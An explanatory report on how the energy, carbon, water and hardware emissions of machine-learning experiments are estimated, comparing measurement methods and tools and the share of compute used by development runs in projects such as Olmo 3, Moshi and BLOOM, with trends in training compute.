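# The energy cost of machine-learning research and of widening access to AI compute

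## How an experiment's energy, carbon and water are counted

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its experiments use electricity to run specialised chips for hours, weeks or months. Generating that electricity and manufacturing the chips both emit greenhouse gases and evaporate water. Access to the chips is very uneven, and governments, universities and charities run programmes that share computing time more widely. We need a way of counting what one experiment uses to judge whether wider access makes the field less sustainable and, if it does, whether researchers and the people who run computing facilities can change enough to make up for the added environmental impact.

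A typical experiment trains a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A small image classifier has a few million of them, and a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has billions. The training program repeatedly feeds in examples, compares the model's output with the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Most of this is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) do thousands at a time. Switching the transistors for each operation takes electricity, which ends up as heat, and the fans or pumps that remove the heat use more electricity. *Counting Carbon* (Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia, 2023) reports the training energy of 95 models published between 2012 and 2021, which ranged from about 10 kilowatt-hours to more than 10,000.

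### From the chip to the building

The count usually starts from the GPU-hour, one GPU reserved for one hour. A run on 16 GPUs for 24 hours takes 384 GPU-hours, and a chip that sits idle while waiting for data still counts in full. GPU-hours on different kinds of chip are not equivalent. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the resources used to develop Olmo 3, a family of openly published language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. It puts the Nvidia H100s used for training at about 600 watts each. A second machine, which generated training data, had AMD chips that the paper counts as two GPUs each, at 200 watts per GPU. The paper totals the two kinds of GPU-hour separately.

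Multiplying GPU-hours by a GPU's average power gives the energy used by the GPUs alone. Their servers also contain ordinary processors, memory, disks, network cards and fans, and depend on switches and management machines. The research group Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that a server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, and that the remaining computing equipment multiplies this by 1.14, for a total of 1.74 times the GPUs' power.

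The building comes next. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a building's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply add a fifth. Mytton, in *How much energy do data centers use?*, gives an industry average of about 1.5 for 2023, with 1.08 at Google's American sites and 1.7 across the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. The whole chain for energy is then:

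data-centre energy = GPU-hours × average power per GPU × server factor × PUE

With the Olmo 3 parameters, GPUs drawing 600 watts each use 600 kilowatt-hours over 1,000 GPU-hours. Multiplying by the server factor of 1.74 gives 1,044 kilowatt-hours, and multiplying that by the PUE of 1.2 gives about 1,253, so less than half of the electricity entering the building reaches the GPUs.

### Carbon, water and manufacturing

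Researchers estimate an experiment's emissions by multiplying its electricity use by carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour. Emissions are measured in carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by how much it warms the planet (methane counts 28 times as much as carbon dioxide over a century). Morrison and colleagues used 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the figure that the local utility in Austin, Texas, had reported for its supply. Their 1,253 kilowatt-hours therefore correspond to about 416 kilograms.

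Some data centres evaporate water on site to cool their machines. Water also evaporates at fuel-burning and nuclear power stations and from hydroelectric reservoirs. Analysts express both on-site and power-station water use in litres per kilowatt-hour and add them. The Olmo 3 data centre recirculates its cooling water in a closed loop, so its on-site figure is zero, and the power stations account for all of the 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour. That comes to about 1,600 litres for the example. The same run could use several times as much water in a building with evaporative cooling or on a grid with more hydropower.

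The last item is embodied emissions, those from making and transporting the hardware, spread over its working life. Nvidia does not publish them for its GPUs. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same laboratory's models, used an existing estimate of 3,700 kilograms of carbon dioxide for a server with eight GPUs. That is 463 kilograms per GPU, or 0.013 kilograms per GPU-hour when spread over every hour of a four-year life. The Olmo 3 study used the same figure, so 1,000 GPU-hours carry 13 kilograms of embodied carbon dioxide, about 3 per cent of the total. The matching figure for water is only 3 litres, but it is a rough estimate that covers the processor and leaves out memory and the rest of the server.

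### Why two honest estimates can differ severalfold

Each step of the calculation involves a choice, and careful researchers choose differently, starting with how they estimate power. One method multiplies the manufacturer's rated power for a chip, the most it should draw under full load (700 watts for an H100), by the running time. This needs no measuring equipment but assumes the chip draws full power throughout. Meta's reports on its Llama models used this method. Morrison and colleagues instead logged the power of an H100 server several times a second in their 2025 study. Its GPUs each drew over 600 watts while training and just over 100 watts whenever the program paused to save a copy of the model.

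The gap between rated and actual power is modest for ordinary training but larger for other work. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trying out answers and receiving a score for each, some GPUs generate the answers while others update the model. Morrison and colleagues found that the updating GPUs in the Olmo 3 project spent about three-quarters of the time waiting and drew between 130 and 220 watts. An estimate from rated power would have overstated their energy use by a factor of three to five. The Uptime Institute, an industry body for data centres, thinks that even training clusters probably average closer to 70 per cent utilisation than 100.

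Studies also differ in how much of the machine they count. The 2025 study counted GPU power and PUE but no other server components, and described its result as a lower bound. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) covers the development of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. The researchers had no power logs, so they assumed the GPUs drew 95 per cent of their rated power, added each of the other server components separately, and then multiplied the total by 1.11 for the cluster's storage and networking and by a PUE of 1.25. With these parameters, 1,000 GPU-hours use roughly 1,600 kilowatt-hours.

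The table below applies several methods to the same 1,000 hours on an H100, all at the Texas carbon intensity and all without manufacturing.

| What the estimate includes | Energy (kWh) | Carbon dioxide (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU only, measured at 600 W | 600 | 199 |
| GPU only, rated at 700 W | 700 | 232 |
| Measured GPU power and PUE of 1.2 | 720 | 239 |
| Measured GPU power, server factor of 1.74, PUE of 1.2 | 1,253 | 416 |
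| 95% of rated power, other components added, cluster overhead, PUE of 1.25 | about 1,600 | about 530 |
| Rated GPU power and Epoch AI's full peak overhead of 2.44 | 1,708 | 567 |

The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, although the arithmetic is correct in each case. The last row is probably too high for a real year of use, because Epoch AI calculated its overhead for a data centre at peak operation, with a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI also took its server factor from the specifications of a newer Nvidia system than the one that trained Olmo 3.

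Any multiplier also lowers the estimate for the rest of the server whenever the GPU slows down, although fans, memory and network cards go on drawing much of their power. For an idle GPU at 175 watts, the 1.74 factor adds about 130 watts for everything around it, while the component-by-component method of López-Rauhut and colleagues would add about 490. Their method has the opposite weakness, since it holds the other components near their maximum all the time, so the true figure probably lies between the two. When they lowered their assumed GPU utilisation from 95 to 70 per cent, their estimate of primary energy fell by only 15 per cent, because their method kept so much of the server's draw fixed.

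The carbon intensity of grid electricity can affect an experiment's emissions more than anything inside the data centre. Most studies use an annual average for a country or region, but the actual figure changes by the hour with demand, wind and sun. In *Carbontracker*, Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020) followed the Danish and British grids for a week in May 2020 and found that training in the cleanest hours could emit a quarter as much as training at the peak in Denmark, and about half as much in Britain. They also estimated the emissions of one training run using live data and then using 2016 averages, and concluded that averages can severely overstate emissions or, in other conditions, understate them.

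Old data has a similar effect. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) put Iowa's carbon intensity at 737 grams per kilowatt-hour, based on a compilation of emission factors published in 2011. The 2025 study of the Allen Institute's models, some of which the institute trained in Iowa, used a state average of 352 grams.

Average carbon intensity describes the whole mix of power stations on a grid, while marginal intensity describes the stations that would supply one more kilowatt-hour. The Green Web Foundation, which publishes software for estimating digital emissions, notes that these stations almost always burn fossil fuel, so marginal figures tend to be higher. The average is suitable for dividing up responsibility for last year's emissions. The marginal figure is more suitable for judging a programme that adds computing that would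 not otherwise happen, although several years of steady new demand can also change which power stations get built.

The remaining choice is whether to count emissions from manufacturing the hardware, which many estimates leave out. Where they are included, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The component figures in the Moshi study add up to about 5,400 kilograms of emissions per eight-GPU server, against the 3,700 behind the Olmo number. The Moshi study also assumes that the hardware is busy for 60 per cent of its four years, whereas the Olmo calculation divides by every hour. Together, these differences give about 0.032 kilograms per GPU-hour, roughly two and a half times the Olmo value. Neither estimate includes the building. Manufacturing makes up a larger share of the carbon footprint when the electricity is low-carbon. It accounted for a third of Moshi's footprint because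 the French grid emits only about 41 grams per kilowatt-hour.

### What the common tools measure

Few researchers do these calculations by hand. The ML Emissions Calculator, which Lacoste and colleagues released in 2019, is a web form that estimates emissions from the type of GPU, the hours used, and the cloud provider and region. It takes the hardware's power from public data instead of measuring it, assumes that every server draws on its local grid, and looks up that grid's carbon intensity. It is convenient because anyone who remembers how long a run took can use it afterward. Lacoste and colleagues called it an approximation with a large margin of error.

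Carbontracker is a program that runs alongside the training code and reads the power draw of the GPU, the processor and the memory. It also fetches the grid's current carbon intensity every 15 minutes where a live source exists. After one epoch, a single pass through the training data, it can predict the total for the full run, so that a researcher can stop the experiment if that total is too high. In tests on medical image models, its energy forecasts were off by 5 to 19 per cent. Anthony and colleagues found in the same tests that the GPU accounted for only 50 to 60 per cent of the energy recorded.

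CodeCarbon works in much the same way and had nearly 2 million downloads by 2025. By default it samples power every 15 seconds. According to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, it reads GPU power directly from the device. It reads processor power from hardware counters if the program has permission, and otherwise estimates it from a model of the processor's load. Memory power is nearly always estimated with a model. On the machines that the developers profiled, the processor estimates ranged from 60 per cent below the hardware counters' readings to 190 per cent above them, according to CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions*. These errors matter less in a GPU server, where the main processors do little of the computing.

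CodeCarbon sets PUE to 1.0 unless the user changes it, which would omit a sixth of the energy used in the Olmo 3 data centre. If it cannot find a regional or national carbon intensity, it uses a world average of 475 grams without recording the substitution in the output file. In the Texas example, that substitution alone would overstate the carbon by 43 per cent. On a shared GPU, CodeCarbon attributes the chip's whole consumption to one user's run. It does not count manufacturing.

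Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, checked two of these approaches against a physical meter. He ran 50 image and language models on a workstation with one GPU and read the true consumption from a wall-socket energy meter. Both methods made errors of up to 40 per cent. The calculator's constant 300 watts was too high for small models and too low for large ones, which raised the machine's power draw to as much as 534 watts. CodeCarbon tracked changes in consumption better but always underestimated it, because it cannot measure the power supply, the fans or other parts. López-Rauhut and colleagues recommend CodeCarbon as accurate, and it is good enough for many purposes, since Fischer's errors are smaller than those caused by leaving out the server or picking the wrong grid figure. He tested models in use, not in training, on a single desktop machine, so the size of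 the error in a large cluster is uncertain.

Whichever tool is used, an estimate is useful to other people only if it is published with the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the PUE and the carbon intensity, so that anyone can redo the calculation with different assumptions. A tracker also covers only the runs in which it is switched on, so a researcher who adds one to the last training script of a year-long project gets no figure for the months of earlier trials.

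## What a published result costs, including the runs nobody reports

A machine-learning paper usually reports scores for one finished model or a small family of them. The final run is the training run that produced the reported model. Before it, and often after it, the researchers also try other designs and settings, lose runs to bugs, and retrain the model with one part removed to learn what that part contributes (an ablation). The compute used for this other work is called development compute. The total-to-final ratio is the compute of the whole project, including development, divided by the compute of the final run. When the ratio is 5, counting only the final run misses four-fifths of the total.

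### The cost relation

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, wrote the cost of a result R as proportional to three quantities multiplied together:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

The computation behind a published result is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of experiments. E grows with the size of the model. Most of the experiments are trials of different hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training starts, such as how far each step moves the model's parameters. E × D is roughly one training run, so the formula treats a project as H runs of the same size. If a model takes 1,000 GPU-hours to train and the researchers try 50 settings, the result takes 50,000 GPU-hours, and a paper that reports only the 1,000 leaves out 98 per cent of the total.

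H, the number of experiments behind a result, can be very large. Schwartz and colleagues cited Google researchers who trained more than 12,800 networks while searching for a better design, and a DeepMind team that tried 1,500 hyperparameter settings on a single fixed design. They also cited evidence that performance improves only with the logarithm of the number of experiments, so going from 100 trials to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 10 to 100. They noted that researchers often underreport H and had studied it less than model size or dataset size.

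"Green AI" treats the computation behind a result as proportional to the computation per example (E), times the size of the training dataset (D), times the number of experiments. The paper calls this a simplification, since changing the settings can change the computation per example, and the formula ignores the number of passes through the dataset. The formula is also of limited use for accounting because development runs are rarely full copies of the final one. Researchers stop bad runs early, test ideas on small models and look for bugs on a handful of GPUs. An exact account has to add up the runs one by one, each with its own E and D, which requires a log of them.

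### An early estimate and its correction

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, had a log of about six months' work on a natural language processing (NLP) model that analyses the grammatical structure of sentences. The project took 4,789 jobs and kept an average of about 60 GPUs busy. They estimated its emissions from the GPU time, the hardware's power draw, an average PUE and the average carbon intensity of American electricity. A single training run emitted about 39 pounds (18 kilograms) of carbon dioxide. The whole project emitted 78,468 pounds (nearly 36 tonnes), a total-to-final ratio of about 2,000.

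The same paper contained a much larger and more famous number, 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), for a neural architecture search, in which a program proposes designs for a network, trains each candidate and keeps the best. Google researchers had run the search and published the number of training steps it took. Strubell and colleagues converted the steps into hours using the published training time of a full-size model, then converted the hours into energy, assuming ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre.

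*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) put the search's emissions at about 3 tonnes, some 88 times lower than the 2019 estimate. The paper was written by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, a mostly Google group that included the researchers behind the search. A factor of nearly 19 came from the 2019 calculation treating each step of the search as a step of full-size training. The search had compared its candidates on a small stand-in task, where each step took far less computation. The remaining factor of about 5 came from Google's chips and data centre, which were more efficient than the averages used in 2019.

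The correction doesn't change the estimate for the sentence-analysis project, which was based on the team's own records. It does make architecture search less important, and Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022) add in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* that developers of very large models now seldom run such searches. An outsider's estimate from published step counts was wrong by a factor of almost 100, which is a good reason to prefer projects whose developers opened their own logs, as several have since done.

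### OLMo and Moshi

Morrison and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Allen Institute for AI made 813 development runs before the final training runs of its OLMo models, which range from 20 million to 13 billion parameters. Researchers used some of these runs to stabilise training or compare starting values for the parameters, and others for scaling-law experiments, in which they train a series of small models to predict how a large one will perform. The development runs used 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours (a megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours). The final runs used 913 megawatt-hours, so the total was 1.5 times the energy of the final runs alone.

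That figure depends on which models count as final. The 913 megawatt-hours include about 84 for six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those as development raises the ratio to 1.7. Using GPU-hours instead of energy also raises it to 1.7, because development took 41 per cent of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours.

Moshi, Kyutai's speech model, is a very different case. It has four parts. The main model, with 7 billion parameters, listens and replies. It was built from Helium, a text language model, and uses Mimi, a tokenizer that converts sound into discrete codes and back. A text-to-speech module generates artificial conversations for the main model to train on. Kyutai logged 3,534 training runs over nine months for everything except Helium, for which it supplied overall totals. López-Rauhut and colleagues sorted the runs by purpose and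 added Helium's totals, which brought the project to 3.26 million GPU-hours and an estimated 5 gigawatt-hours (5 million kilowatt-hours).

Training the final versions took less than 4 per cent of the compute. Design work and hyperparameter tuning, including work on directions that the team later dropped, took 71 per cent. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14 per cent. Ablations and safety analyses, most of which the team ran after training the final model, took 11 per cent. Within the logged runs, testing the model during training took about a tenth of the compute, and a quarter of the larger tests consisted of generating samples for people to judge.

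Runs longer than about one GPU-month (one GPU working for a month) made up 13 per cent of the total and used 89 per cent of the compute. Just 19 runs, each longer than three GPU-years, used 30 per cent. Although 1,472 runs failed, 42 per cent of all those logged, they used only a tenth of the compute because Kyutai cancelled most of them quickly. The 80 ablation runs used about as much as all the failures combined, because 13 of them took more than a GPU-year each. López-Rauhut and colleagues therefore advise researchers to take most care over runs longer than a GPU-month.

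These figures explain why H makes a poor multiplier. The log contains 3,534 experiments, yet the whole project used only about 26 times the compute of its final runs. An average logged run took around 800 GPU-hours, whereas the final pretraining of the main model took something like 46,000. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training on a large general dataset.)

The energy shares are less certain than the GPU-hour shares, because López-Rauhut and colleagues had to assume the same power draw for every run. Debugging and early experiments probably kept the chips less busy, so they likely used a somewhat smaller share of the electricity than estimated.

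### Olmo 3 and the cost of training a model to reason

Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's next generation of models, comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each size has an instruction-following version and a reasoning version, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours on the main cluster. The final runs used 1.49 million of these, and development used the other 82.2 per cent.

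The models go through more training stages than their predecessors. Mid-training follows pretraining and is a shorter continuation on selected data, which also increases the length of text the model can handle at once. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates worked answers, and in preference optimisation it learns to favour the better of two answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The table gives the compute for each stage.

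| Stage | All runs (GPU-hours) | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Total-to-final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 14 |
| Preference optimisation | 67,000 | 1,900 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 12 |
| Whole project | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 5.6 |

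Mid-training's final runs used only 4 per cent of the compute for all final runs, but experiments on which data to use, and in what proportions, brought the whole stage to a surprising 30 per cent of the project's compute.

The project used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours, including roughly 2 gigawatt-hours, not shown in the table, for generating training data on the AMD machine. The total-to-final energy ratio is about 5.3 without the data generation and 6.3 with it.

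Morrison and colleagues also compared the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. The post-training specific to the reasoning version used 98,464 kilowatt-hours, about 17 times as much as the 5,659 used for the instruction-following version. Nearly all of the difference came from generating answers during reinforcement learning, which took 87 per cent of the reasoning version's post-training energy. Its answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and some ran to almost 33,000.

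The factor of 17 applies to a fairly small quantity. Pretraining the same model took 1.42 million kilowatt-hours, so the reasoning version's extra training added about 7 per cent. Across all four models, the final reinforcement-learning runs took 115,000 GPU-hours, while the experiments leading up to them took 1.3 million.

### Comparing the two Olmo studies

In their Olmo 3 paper, Morrison and colleagues wrote that development had grown from about 50 per cent of total compute in their 2025 study to 82 per cent. The 2025 figures give a lower starting share. That study's abstract put development at about half of training, not half of the total. Development used 459 megawatt-hours and training used 913, so development accounted for a third of the combined energy. Its share of GPU-hours was 41 per cent. On either measure, the rise was steeper than the researchers described.

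Their comparison of emissions errs in the other direction. They estimated that Olmo 3 emitted 4,251 tonnes, about eight times the 493 tonnes of the earlier models, and attributed the increase to larger models and a more complex pipeline. But only the newer calculation includes the server factor of 1.74, and without it the increase is about fivefold. Also excluding data generation, which has no counterpart in the 2025 total, reduces the increase to about fourfold.

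### Other accounts

BLOOM is a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters, built by an international research collaboration. López-Rauhut and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, who found that the final training took 31 per cent of the compute, which means the project used about 3.2 times as much compute as the final training alone. The true ratio is probably higher, because the analysis counted only the work done on the same cluster as the final training.

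Noor, a set of four Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters, is at the low end of the range, with a total-to-final ratio of 1.4. Lakim and colleagues put the project's electricity use at 59 megawatt-hours, of which the main training runs used 41.6 and research experiments 10.7. The rest went on processing and storing data and on the researchers' own laptops and screens. The team experimented on models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer and used at most a fifth of the final dataset, which kept the experiments' energy use down. It calculated most of the training energy from a formula rather than measuring it. Lakim and colleagues also counted air travel, and three return trips between Paris and Abu Dhabi by four scientists made up 18 per cent of the project's emissions.

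Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the logged production runs for version 1.5 used about 2 million GPU-hours (1.1 gigawatt-hours) and the whole project 9 million (5 gigawatt-hours). The project total is 4.5 times the production figure, but the production figure leaves out post-training, so some of the remaining 7 million hours belong to final runs. Neither figure includes the roughly 5 gigawatt-hours used to pretrain version 1.0, whose parameters were the starting point for version 1.5.

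Commercial laboratories publish nothing comparable, but Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis by Denain and Wu of Epoch AI (2026), who estimated from financial disclosures that final training runs made up 10 to 23 per cent of research compute spending at three major AI companies. By that estimate, total research compute spending was between 4.3 and 10 times the spending on final runs.

| Project | Measured by | Share taken by final runs | Total-to-final ratio | Main qualification |
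|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-analysis model (2019) | Emissions | 0.05% | about 2,000 | Very small final model |
| Noor (2022) | Electricity | 70% | 1.4 | Total includes storage and laptops |
| BLOOM (2023) | Compute | 31% | 3.2 | Covers one cluster only |
| OLMo (2025) | GPU energy | 67% | 1.5 | 1.7 by GPU-hours |
| Moshi, whole project (2026) | GPU-hours | under 4% | about 26 | Text model's share comes from overall totals |
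| Moshi, text language model only | GPU-hours | 15.5% | 6.5 | Overall totals, no run-by-run log |
| Moshi, main speech model only | GPU-hours | about 2.5% | about 40 | Excludes the other three parts |
| Olmo 3 (2026) | GPU-hours | 18% | 5.6 | Excludes data generation |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | GPU-hours | 22% | 4.5 | Production figure excludes post-training |
| Three AI companies (2026) | Spending | 10–23% | 4.3–10 | Company-wide research budgets |

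### Why the ratio varies so much

López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute Moshi's high ratio largely to novelty. Language models have had years of refinement, and developers can use published scaling laws to settle many questions with small runs. Speech-to-speech models had no such body of results, so Kyutai had to run more of its experiments at or near full size. Comparing models within the project supports this, since the laboratory, hardware and period were the same. The ratio was 6.5 for the standard text model and about 40 for the main speech model. The text-to-speech module is a variant of the main model, and Kyutai had already settled the hard design questions when it built the module. Final runs made up 8 to 11 per cent of the module's compute, against 1 to 4 per cent for the main model.

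Novelty cannot be the whole explanation, because López-Rauhut and colleagues class the tokenizer as one of the more standard parts, yet its final run took 0.9 per cent of its compute, a ratio of about 110. The more likely reason is that the tokenizer was small. Researchers can repeat a small run many times, but before a run that takes a large share of the available compute, they have to settle as much as possible on smaller models. The same pattern fits the sentence-analysis model of 2019, which took very little compute to train once, but its developers trained thousands of versions of it. It also fits preference optimisation in Olmo 3, where trials took 65,000 GPU-hours and final training took 1,900. A project with a high ratio can therefore have a small footprint. Noor and OLMo have the lowest ratios in the table, but OLMo used many times more electricity than the 2019 project.

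Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise between their two studies to the added training stages. Each stage has its own data, settings and design choices, so it needs its own round of experiments. A pretraining-only pipeline needs one round, and they count at least six in Olmo 3. The argument is sound, but their stage-by-stage figures suggest that it explains only part of the increase. Pretraining alone had a ratio of 3.2 in Olmo 3, about twice the figure for the whole 2025 project, which included some mid-training experiments. The later stages raised the ratio to 5.6. The institute also seems to have experimented more on pretraining itself, which the longer pipeline doesn't explain.

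Morrison and colleagues expect the ratio to keep rising. Models that use tools or carry out long tasks need longer practice answers during reinforcement learning. Automated research systems, in which language models repeatedly revise the training recipe and rerun it, could add many more runs to each stage.

Part of the variation comes from differences in what each project counts. Kyutai was a new laboratory and Moshi was its first large project, so its logs cover all the exploratory work. An established laboratory draws on knowledge from earlier projects whose compute is counted elsewhere or not at all. The BLOOM figure leaves out work on other machines, and the Apertus figure leaves out the model that Apertus started from. None of these boundaries is wrong, but a project that starts from someone else's model will appear to use less compute than one that starts from nothing.

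### Whether these projects represent the field

The detailed accounts come from a handful of laboratories that chose to publish them, and nearly all concern language or speech models that took tens of thousands of GPU-hours or more. This selection could bias the result in either direction. A laboratory that keeps good logs may also waste less, and a non-profit has less money to spend on experiments than a large company. But a first project like Moshi probably involved more trial and error than later ones will.

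The company estimate is the best available check, and it agrees fairly well with the open projects. The final runs of Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, at 18 and 22 per cent, fall inside its range of 10 to 23 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because a company's research budget also pays for work that never leads to a released model, whereas the Olmo 3 count follows a single family. Denain and Wu also note that research runs tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do. Development's share of the energy should therefore be slightly smaller than its share of the spending. In Olmo 3, development used 80.9 per cent of GPU energy and 82.2 per cent of GPU-hours.

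The largest gap in the evidence is on ordinary academic papers. The 2019 sentence-analysis project is the only example here, and its ratio of 2,000 is unlikely to be typical, because the project used 60 GPUs for six months to develop a model that trained in days. The table has no entries for vision, robotics, biology or the many other areas that use machine learning.

Much of that work also has no single final run. A paper that compares ten methods on five datasets, with three repetitions of each, reports 150 runs, all of which are part of the result. Ablations raise the same question on a larger scale, because researchers usually publish them. Moshi's final training, ablations and safety analyses together account for about 15 per cent of the project's compute. The project therefore used roughly 7 times the compute behind its published results, compared with 26 times the compute of its final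 runs. Authors who report a multiplier need to state whether it is relative to the final runs or to all the published results.

So no standard multiplier will turn the cost of a final run into the cost of a result. A factor of 5 would be about right for Olmo 3 and Apertus, more than three times too high for Noor and five times too low for Moshi. A record of all the GPU-hours a project used is much more reliable, and on a shared computer the operator usually has one. The figure of 9 million GPU-hours for Apertus came from such a record, the allocation on a national supercomputer, which covers successful runs, failed runs and forgotten tests.

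## How the compute and energy behind published work have grown

The electricity that machine-learning research uses in a year is the number of papers multiplied by the average number of experiments per paper and the average energy per experiment. If researchers wrote 20 per cent more papers, ran 50 per cent more experiments for each one and used twice the energy per experiment, the total would rise 3.6-fold. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for the whole field, though there is good evidence on parts of each.

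Most published growth rates describe the few models that are the largest or most capable of their time. Ordinary papers use far less energy. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimated that the final run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used 32.8 gigawatt-hours. Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Green Recommender Systems*, estimated that a typical paper on recommender systems (programs that suggest products, films or songs) used about 6,000 kilowatt-hours, including all its trial runs. GPT-4's final run used as much electricity as about 5,400 of those papers. We can infer little about one group's growth from the other's, and an average over both mostly reflects the few largest models.

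### Record-setting models

OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, and Schwartz and colleagues used the figure in 2019 to argue for greener research. The estimate runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaZero, a 2017 game-playing program. That is roughly eight- to twelvefold growth a year, depending on whether the period is counted as six years or five.

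Epoch AI's later *Data on AI Models* puts growth in training compute at a slower 4.4-fold a year since 2010, which would be about 7,000-fold over six years. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of end points, since a line from one modest model to one exceptionally large run is steeper than a trend fitted to hundreds of models.

Training compute for the largest language models has since grown a little faster than the long-run average. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. Among the five largest models at any time, it has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

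Energy has grown more slowly than compute because newer chips do more work per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts that improvement at roughly 40 per cent a year, so fivefold annual growth in compute implies about 3.6-fold growth in energy. Epoch AI also estimates that the power drawn by the largest training runs has grown 2.2-fold a year and their duration 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which together imply 3.1-fold growth in energy. The final runs of the largest models have therefore used three to four times as much energy each year as the year before. Epoch AI compares the energy used in Grok 4's final run with a year's use by a town of 4,000 Americans.

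The largest training runs now draw more than 100 megawatts. Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest runs in 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. Runs may stop getting longer before then. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train a model for more than about nine months, and the trend would reach that limit around 2027. Developers could then train on more chips at once instead, which would increase the power each run draws.

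### Estimating energy model by model

Morand and colleagues estimated energy for individual models instead of multiplying trends. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, meaning those that advanced the state of the art or had wide influence. Of its 897 entries, 234 had enough information for an estimate. For 131 of these, the database gave the number of chips and the training time, which together give GPU-hours. For the other 103, they divided the number of training operations by the chip's peak speed, then corrected for chips rarely reaching that speed. They calibrated the correction on 100 models for which both methods worked, and found that chips averaged about 27 per cent of their peak.

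They then multiplied the GPU-hours by the chips' rated power and added the energy used by the rest of the server and the building. GPT-4's 57 million GPU-hours came to 27.4 gigawatt-hours for the servers and 5.4 for cooling and other overheads. Across all the models, training energy grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025, but release date explains only about a third of the variation in energy (on a logarithmic scale), because developers still release small models alongside very large ones.

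The trend is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. Morand and colleagues' average carbon footprint rose by 10 per cent when they assumed that chips average 20 per cent of their peak speed, and fell by 17 per cent when they assumed 35. Their larger errors come from assuming that each model trained on the electricity grid of its developers' home country. For BLOOM, the open multilingual model, they estimated 220 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a published figure of 50 to 80. That assumption doesn't affect their energy estimates. They also counted only final training runs, so if development has taken a growing share of compute, as it did between the two Olmo studies, the energy used by whole projects has risen faster than their trend.

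The impact of making the hardware has grown too, because developers use more chips per model and each chip takes more resources to make. Morand, Ligozat and Névéol (2024), in *How Green Can AI Be?*, compiled the specifications of 167 Nvidia workstation cards released between 2013 and 2023. Processor area grew steadily and memory grew by about 30 per cent a year, and both tend to raise manufacturing emissions. In the 2025 study, manufacturing made up a median of 23 per cent of a model's carbon footprint (range 12 to 58 per cent). It also accounted for nearly all of the metal depletion, which Morand and colleagues weighted by scarcity and expressed as an equivalent mass of antimony.

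Morand and colleagues' manufacturing figures are higher than those in the Olmo studies. Their 3,300 tonnes for GPT-4 works out to about 0.058 kilograms per GPU-hour, more than four times the value Morrison and colleagues used for Olmo 3. Much of the difference comes from Morand and colleagues' assumption that a server lasts only three years and is in use half the time.

### Ordinary papers

In the earliest broad survey, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia sampled 500 papers from 2012 to 2021 on five tasks, including image classification and machine translation, and asked the first authors for missing details. They got answers for 77 papers, which described 95 models. Average emissions per model rose about 100-fold over the period, but there was no consistent rise within each task. Emissions from translation models, for example, peaked in 2019.

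A few very large models account for much of the rise in the average. The median model took 72 chip-hours to train, while the largest took more than 400,000. The chips in the sample were rated at 180 to 300 watts, so the median run used 13 to 22 kilowatt-hours, not counting the rest of the machine. Even this sample leans towards strong models, since those in it scored on average within 8 per cent of the best result of their time.

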